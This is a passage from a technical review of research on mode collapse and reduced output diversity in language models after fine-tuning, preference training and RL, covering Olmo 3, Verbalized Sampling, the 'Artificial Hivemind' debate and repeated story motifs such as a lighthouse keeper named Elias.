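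Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the variety of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts became slightly more alike.

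In early tests on models that follow general instructions, however, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures work best on short texts. They also found that a stronger penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model reduced the variety of the summaries, although the reward formula in the first section predicts an increase. Because they used the fine-tuned model as their baseline, they could not tell how much variety fine-tuning itself had removed. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured in single tokens or finished texts.

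### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the losses from the base model onwards because the Allen Institute published Olmo 3 after every stage of training. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three series:

- Think (three versions) reasons before it answers. It went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.
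- Instruct (three versions) answers directly. It went through the same three stages with different data, starting from the fine-tuned Think model.
- RL-Zero (six versions) skipped the first two stages. Each version is the base model after reinforcement learning with one kind of reward, such as rewards for mathematics or for code.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, reasoning, instructions, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to every prompt and removed Think's reasoning to compare only final answers. They measured variety mainly by the average distance between sentence embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

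| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both lost about two thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Instruct's own fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of that loss, leaving it 38% below the base model. Preference training then removed much of the restored variety.

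Reinforcement learning had little effect on variety on average, but it had a larger effect on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by 37% of the base model's level, the largest loss at any stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning may have removed little variety from the RL-Zero models because it changed them little overall. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems in one try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their results therefore need not conflict with *Echo Chamber*, in which one format quickly took over. The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

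The actual losses may be larger than those in the table, because the base model would probably have given more varied answers at its recommended temperature than at the study's lower one.

### More varied words, fewer meanings

The Vendi score measures how many entirely different answers a model's 16 answers amount to. Averaged over the tasks, it fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for a finished model. On GSM8K, the final score was 1.3.

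Counts of word sequences did not show this loss. On most tasks, the wording stayed as varied or became more so. The contrast was sharpest in story writing, where Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Janus noticed that base models tend to repeat earlier parts of a text, which may explain some of the base model's low score for wording.

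The stories also improved, with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, preferring the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct are therefore better for someone who wants one good story, but someone who wants 16 different ones would get much less variety from them than from the base model.

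Think lost the most variety on questions about values (78% on the value questions in the PRISM data set) and common misconceptions (79% on TruthfulQA). A separate program checked whether the answers contradicted one another. Think's PRISM answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's answers mostly agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's answers expressed different points of view or were merely inconsistent.

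The loss of variety also made it less useful to ask a model the same question several times. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers, a common technique, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, it lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often a misconception.

### Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

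Some of the lost variety was only variety among wrong answers. A base model that gets a problem wrong in eight different ways produces varied answers, and training that removes those errors will lower any measure of variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. The part of the drop that also appears among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from fewer errors.

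As an invented example, suppose training lowers the average distance among all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and among right answers from 0.20 to 0.08. The first drop is 0.20 and the second is 0.12, so 60% of the loss is genuine narrowing.

The actual shares differed widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
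| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The low figure for HumanEval may be misleading, because sentence embeddings are a poor way to compare programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code instead, Think's correct solutions to HumanEval had an average distance of 0.53. They compared this with 0.89 for the base model and RL-Zero, but that figure comes from a different benchmark, MBPP, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

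About 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were right, and those had a Vendi score of 1.7. Think and Instruct gave more right answers, around 15 of 16 on GSM8K, but their right answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most tasks. A larger set of right answers has more chances to include a different method, so the real narrowing is probably somewhat greater than these scores indicate.

### Why the loss came at different stages

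Karouzos and colleagues link the timing of the loss of variety to the training data. Only two models generated Think's fine-tuning examples, while Instruct's came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model trained to imitate two similar models will acquire their narrow range.

This also suggests why preference training removed so little variety from Think. By then, the better and the worse answer in a pair were both close to what the model usually wrote, so training on the difference had little effect. Instruct still gave a wider range of answers, and preference training removed the rarer ones.

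Reasoning before answering might also have led Think to the same answer every time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block of reasoning at the start of each reply, which made Think answer at once. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the checkable tasks. Variety rose slightly in story writing, where the average distance increased by 0.046, but it did not return on any group of tasks, so the loss is in the model itself.

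The evidence that the training data caused the loss is weaker. Karouzos and colleagues found that the data and the stage of the loss varied together, but they did not train otherwise identical models on examples from two writers and from many. The two sets of examples also differed in content, since Instruct's included calls to outside programs and no written reasoning, and Instruct started from a model that had already lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they conclude in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse. Both series also ended with about the same amount of variety, so Instruct's broader data may have delayed the loss without preventing it.

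### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading explanation for the losses of variety in preference training and RLHF. It traces mode collapse to typicality bias, human raters' preference for familiar text over equally good alternatives. Psychologists have long known that people come to like what they see often and more readily believe statements that are easy to read.

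A base model's probability for a text is a convenient measure of its familiarity, because the model learned to predict a huge body of writing. Leaving out random noise, *Verbalized Sampling* splits the reward for an answer y into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p_base(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α is the strength of the bias. The first section gave the ideal result of training with a penalty of weight β as p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

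p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log p_base(y))

The last factor is the same as p_base(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, they share the same quality factor, which cancels. Their probabilities are then proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes this power greater than 1, which favours the more common answers as a low temperature does, but acts on whole answers rather than single tokens.

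For example, suppose a base model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally funny one 40% of the time. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Since 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010, the split becomes 88/12, whereas without the bias it would have stayed at 60/40.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far above what chance would produce.

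However, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may also assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a justified preference for better-written answers.

The estimates also do not show how strongly the bias acts in training. Zhang and colleagues calculated the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the per-token average, α must be divided by 100 for a 100-token answer. With α at 0.57 and the penalty β at 0.1, the power would then be 1.06, and a 60/40 split would become about 61/39. With β at 0.001, the power would be 6.7, and the same split would become about 94/6.

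Olmo 3 lost the most variety in supervised fine-tuning, which does not use ratings, so typicality bias cannot explain that loss. The bias could have contributed to the variety Instruct lost in preference training, but GPT models judged some of the preference pairs, and the HelpSteer test concerns human raters.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces a particular joke. The most typical response to a request for a distribution is a set of different jokes with plausible probabilities.

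They tested it on models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They collected 30 responses for each of 100 poems, 100 stories and 100 jokes. The table gives the average distance between embeddings as a percentage.

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
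| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Variety was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with single requests, and the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. People who compared pairs of texts also found more variety. Their average rating for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The simplest form of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

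Users can ask for still more variety by setting a probability limit, such as requesting five responses that each have a probability below 0.01. The added variety also helped when GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics questions for training Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model's average accuracy on three tests was 26.1% with questions requested one at a time, 30.5% with lists and 32.7% with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 27.2% without this training.

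Most of the gain in the table comes from asking for five responses at once rather than from asking for probabilities. For jokes, the list accounts for 28.8 of the 32.5 points. People rated pairs of jokes from plain lists 2.93 on average, almost the same as pairs from lists with probabilities. The model can avoid repeating jokes already in the list, which doesn't require access to the base model's distribution.

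*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage in asking for a probability with each answer. It compared Verbalized Sampling, which does this, with a prompt that asks for all the answers in one list, on questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o gave as many as 50 answers, coverage was 89.8% with the plain list and 84.3% with probabilities. With Llama 8B, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. A plain list is therefore about as good for factual questions. The case for adding probabilities is better for poems and stories, where the gains were larger and human readers noticed them.

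### Collapse without biased raters

Zhang and colleagues argue that biased ratings would cause collapse even with a perfect training method. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual training objective would cause collapse even if the rewards contained no bias. The two explanations use the same formula and can both be right.

As the first section explained, small differences in reward have exponential effects. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives an extreme example using a common penalty, β = 0.001. If two answers are equally probable in the starting model and one receives 0.1 more reward, ideal training makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other, a 44-digit number. The difference in reward could have this effect whether it reflects a rater's taste for familiar text or a slight real advantage.

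When the better answer is also the rarer one, β decides which of them wins. The two are equally probable after training if

β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log p₁ − log p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities in the starting model. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare answer had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The common answer did win with β at 0.15, and the rare one with β at 0.10. No single value of β can balance many answers at once, so adjusting the penalty mostly changes which answer the model repeats.

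GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the rewards. They pick the good answer z that is most probable in the starting model and give every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · (log p_base(z) − log p_base(y))

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for ideal training cancels p_base(y), so all the good answers end up equally probable. In the notation of *Verbalized Sampling*, the bonus acts like a typicality bias of α = −β, which makes the exponent 1 + α/β zero. In the reported experiments, variety increased with no loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

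*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different correction: dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. Under ideal training, the model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. Builders no longer need the penalty to prevent collapse and can use it only to keep the model close to its starting point.

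The explanations predict different outcomes for answers that raters should score equally. The formula preserves the ratio between the answers' probabilities if their rewards are equal, while typicality bias widens it. A direct test would track such pairs through training, using ratings from people and from a program that checks only correctness.

Variety scores can also rise without much benefit to readers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that stories from a model trained with methods meant to preserve variety still converged on the same emotional arcs and the same kinds of opening. Developers normally test such methods with wording and embedding scores, which can miss these patterns. A later section covers one recurring story, about a lighthouse keeper.

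### Models that vary too much

All the losses in Olmo 3 are measured against its base model, which may not have had the right amount of variety itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compared models' answers with people's, and found both too much variety and too little.

They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution p over possible answers, this collision probability is

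C(p) = Σ p(a)²

R is the model's collision probability, C, divided by the human one. If people split 50/50 on a question, their C is 0.5. If the model splits 90/10, its C is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and R is 1.64. An R above 1 means the model shows less variety than people (mode collapse), and an R below 1 means it shows more (over-dispersion). Computer programs are rarely identical, so for those the researchers used the similarity of the code's structure.

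The four tested models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and had already gone through instruction training. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio of 0.74 means that a model's programs offer about 1.35 times as many effective choices as the accepted human solutions.

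Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on people's survey answers and programs. As the number of examples grew, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. They explain this by proving that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data it must bring the model's variety close to the human level, although a model trained on too little data can still be more or less varied than people.

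This fits the results for Olmo 3 better than the title might suggest. Fine-tuning moves a model's variety towards that of its examples, which is wide when they come from thousands of survey respondents and narrow when they come from two language models with similar tendencies. It is still unclear whether the method also works for essays or stories, where human examples are far from covering all the possibilities.

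### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Instruction training can stop a model from sampling from a distribution one answer at a time, even though the model still knows the distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

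These results agree with what Janus saw in 2022 and explain why raising the temperature failed. On some tasks, the model's top answer was so much more probable than the alternatives that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, well above OpenAI's maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always choosing A when the target is 70/30 gives an error of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o had to produce one answer per call, and no change of wording brought it below 0.43. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single call, the error was 0.03.

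The prompts behind that last figure stated the target, so the model could simply repeat it. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model has to know or estimate how people answered. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when it answered as 100 imaginary Americans in turn, and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly. In repeated trials, 57% of the imaginary people gave the same answer to a question all 50 times.

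The tendency grew with instruction training. In three pairs of models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the base model had an average error of about 0.2 and the instruction-trained version had 0.34 to 0.54. The Mistral model's developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so human preferences cannot be the only cause. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error rose at each stage:

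| OLMo 2 after | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| Preference training | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Fine-tuning and preference training produced about equal increases here, whereas the Olmo 3 Think model's variety dropped sharply during fine-tuning. The two studies don't conflict, because they measured different abilities on different models, but neither pattern is a general rule about which stage is more harmful.

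Continued pretraining did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, and its error was 0.168, slightly below the 0.203 of the base model it started from. Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of instruction training. They calculated the difference in parameters between a Qwen base model and its instruction-trained version, then added varying amounts of that difference to the base model. The error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it.

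Researchers who use chatbots in place of survey respondents can get better estimates by asking the model for the whole distribution of answers. If they need a separate answer from each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the answer options and rewording the question in every call, which lowered the error by 21%. The variety has to come from the prompts because the model still gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt.

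## Similar answers from different models

Someone who finds a chatbot repetitive can switch to another company's, but this helps only if the two give different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies often give nearly the same answers. Later papers named the effect after the title.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 open-ended requests from real messages that people had sent to GPT-4. These requests, such as for a story or a motto, have many acceptable answers. For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 of them and had each model answer every one 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and with top-p sampling at 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail.

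They compared the sentence embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two answers. The result is one minus the distance used for Olmo 3, so a higher value means more similar answers. Similarity within a model is the average over all pairs of its 50 answers to a prompt. Similarity between two models is the average over pairs with one answer from each.

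The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.81, and when asked to advertise a phone case, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

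Another test pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each prompt and selected the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models.

### Metaphors about time

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of the answers' embeddings, reduced to two dimensions, seems to show two clusters. Answers in the larger cluster compare time to a river, and those in the smaller one compare it to a weaver.

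In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and added 11 topics. Even a two-dimensional picture, which preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, showed more than two groups for every topic. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found at least four groups for every topic.

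They also had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and note what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a thief in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers used more than one metaphor. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of their models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

The answers therefore contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. Among the newer models' answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated, but they show that time was a favourable example for demonstrating it. Of their 12 topics, time had the least variety within a model and the third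 least when they pooled all the models.

### Why answers to the same question are alike

A high similarity between two models' answers may mean only that both models stayed on the subject. Two strangers explaining how to remove a red wine stain will both mention the fabric and cold water, and probably salt, so their explanations will resemble each other far more than either resembles a film review, even though neither person copied the other. To find out whether models are unusually alike, researchers need to compare the similarity between models' answers with the similarity between different people's answers to the same question.

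Schaeffer and colleagues had no such human answers, so they built a stricter comparison from the original models' answers. They looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude Fable 5) | 0.70 | 20% |
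| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a clustering method) | 0.72 | 32% |

Even pairs of answers with different ideas often scored above 0.8 for similarity, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. A smaller effect remains: in one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. That figure covers only pairs from the same model, so it is weak evidence about similarity between models.

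The stricter comparison can't replace a comparison with human answers. People also repeat ideas, such as the river metaphor, which goes back to Heraclitus, so excluding pairs with the same idea may make the models look too uniform. But models may also share a writing style, which would raise the similarity of the comparison pairs and hide part of the effect.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same problem, because nobody knows what it would be for 25 people. The count would be 1 if each model's answers were clearly different from the other models', and about 22 if the 50 answers were drawn at random.

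Schaeffer and colleagues "do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real". They argue only that the published evidence doesn't establish it. They began to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the answers as a baseline.

Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, but they revised their paper on 6 October 2026, about a week after the critique appeared. In the revision, they describe the time metaphors as two visually prominent regions and acknowledge that answers to unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline. The revision's reference list does not include the critique.

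### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave the same three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from seven companies. One test asks for creative uses of an object such as a fork. Another asks for a chain of words, each suggested by the one before, and the last asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average distance between the answers of two people or two models.

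| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike on every test. Wording explains some of the difference. In the test with objects, counting only one-word answers halved the gap, but a clear gap remained.

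The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so answers can score well on such a test even when many of them are alike. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports that GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists of unrelated words.

Some of the 102 people recruited online might have used a chatbot, so Wenger and Kenett compared the group's answers with answers that other researchers had collected in person, mostly before chatbots were common. The two sets of answers were roughly similar in variety.

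*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from volunteers and 23 freely available models to the same 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two people, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person would.

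These figures help to settle how large the effect is, because Davey and colleagues used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. A similarity of 0.750 is 0.64 above the 0.11 for unrelated prompts but only 0.093 above the figure for people, about a seventh as much. The ratio is rough because the studies used different prompts, but the comparison supports both the critics' objection to the original baseline and the claim that models are more alike than people.

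Length may account for part of the excess. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, and longer answers can overlap more. Davey and colleagues found that cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result for repeated answers from one model, but they did not repeat this check for answers from different models.

Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque, which lowers similarity without adding useful variety. The better a model translated into a language, the more similar its own repeated answers in that language were, compared with people's. If the relationship is causal, improving models in less common languages could make their answers in those languages more uniform.

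### Whether models are becoming more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It grouped them into nine periods by release date and compared models from different companies within each period. In the test with objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

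Patel and colleagues made 1,000 random selections of a model to represent each company, and the downward trend appeared in all of them. But the trend is slight on ordinary requests, and a trend among models can't be used to tell how far they are from people.

### Asking for less common answers

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety. Most pairs of answers remained very similar, so they concluded in the original version of the paper that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is not evidence about other ways of using a model, especially since min-p's own human evaluations do not show that it increases variety.

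They tested five new wordings of the request for a metaphor. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five wordings made the embeddings more varied on most measures. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify fell from 48% to about 34%.

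The gain in ideas is less certain. The share of answers that Claude Fable 5 could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

Prompting has also failed to make answers from different models as varied as those from people. When Wenger and Kenett told their seven models to be as original and bold as possible, the average distance between answers in the test with objects rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two fifths of the gap with people. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar limit for design problems. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still favoured digital and technological solutions.

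### Possible causes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. Developers also train them on other models' answers, sometimes unknowingly, because the web now contains so many of them. Companies may also use similar preference data, and typicality bias would then push their models towards the same familiar answers.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found evidence that the similarity begins in pretraining. They had three base models complete a chatbot-style reply that began "Sure! Happy to help" and then introduced a metaphor. The table gives each model's most common choice in 100 answers.

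| | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The answers were more varied without the chatbot-like opening. The base models had therefore already learned strong, partly shared preferences that a suitable prompt could bring out.

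In a further experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each topic. If the model already favoured that metaphor, it rose to between 48% and 92% of the model's answers. A single example of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, but the model adopted the metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies. This qualifies their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Commercial fine-tuning data can contain the same phrase far more than seven times.

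Recent pretraining data include text by chatbots, and a base model could have learned its favourite metaphors from them. The result for base models therefore doesn't show that human writing is the source either. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data directly, but their preliminary analysis suggests that a metaphor's frequency in those data is not enough to predict which one a model will favour.

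Researchers could train base models on different samples of text written only before ChatGPT's release in 2022. If the models still favoured the same answers, human writing alone would be enough to cause the similarity. To measure the effect of other models' answers, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on answers to the same questions, using answers from people for one copy and from a different chatbot for each of the others. If training on other models' outputs matters, each copy trained on a chatbot's answers should answer more like that chatbot and pick up its unusual phrases as well as common metaphors.

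If similar preference data makes different companies' models give similar answers, those answers should become more alike during preference training, and more so when the companies use the same ratings. Fortier and colleagues found that Olmo 3 and another open family, Tülu 3, already repeated themselves heavily after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages added only a little more repetition. Preference training is therefore probably not the main cause of repetition within those models. The researchers did not measure whether preference training made the two families more like each other.

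Ratings could still make different models' answers more similar. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. The scores matched the human ratings less well for answers that people considered about equally good. If several companies use reward models that arbitrarily give higher scores to the same answers, their models will learn to produce those answers more often.

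Existing comparisons between companies can't separate these explanations. Wenger and Kenett found that five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from seven companies. This suggests that the similarity comes mostly from something the companies share, which could be web text, chatbot answers or training methods. Patel and colleagues also say their trend could reflect any of these.

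## The lighthouse keeper named Elias

Names and settings are easier to search for in training data than metaphors, because a metaphor such as time as a river can be worded in many ways. When users ask for a story without giving other details, current chatbots often write about a lighthouse and often name its keeper Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured how often such details recur and searched one model's training data for their source.

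The repetition has been growing for years. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) studied 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different points of view.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno tested Olmo 3 Think and three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words. They chose small models to save money, but report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

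Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, listed the characters' first names, the settings and the jobs in each story. Hamilton and Mimno checked that the listed phrases appeared in the stories, split them into single words, and dropped any word that fewer than half of the models had used, which left 663 words. They then used changepoint analysis, which finds where the pattern in a series of numbers changes abruptly, to separate a small core of very common words from the rest.

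The core has 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven jobs (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place (lighthouse). At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Adding the next 50 words raised coverage to 98%.

The press exaggerated Elias's role. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* reported that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two thirds of the stories. That figure covers stories with some combination of "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper", so it could include stories about a lighthouse keeper with another name.

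Hamilton and Mimno describe the differences between models as small. This is true of the setting but not of the names, as the rates per million words show:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

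Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories. Claude wrote the most about lighthouses and titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", but it hardly ever used any of the three names.

### The search through Olmo 3's data

These details are rare in human fiction. In a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words, about 900 times less often than in the generated stories. Of 272,600 amateur stories posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts, only 235 mention a lighthouse.

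Hamilton and Mimno chose the words because they were common in the models' stories, so some gap was certain. But that choice cannot account for a difference this large.

Hamilton and Mimno then examined Olmo 3's pretraining data, about 3.89 billion documents, most of them written by people. They trained a small program to pick out the fiction. Even in the fiction, "lighthouse" appears only 4.6 times per million words and "Elara" 1.2 times.

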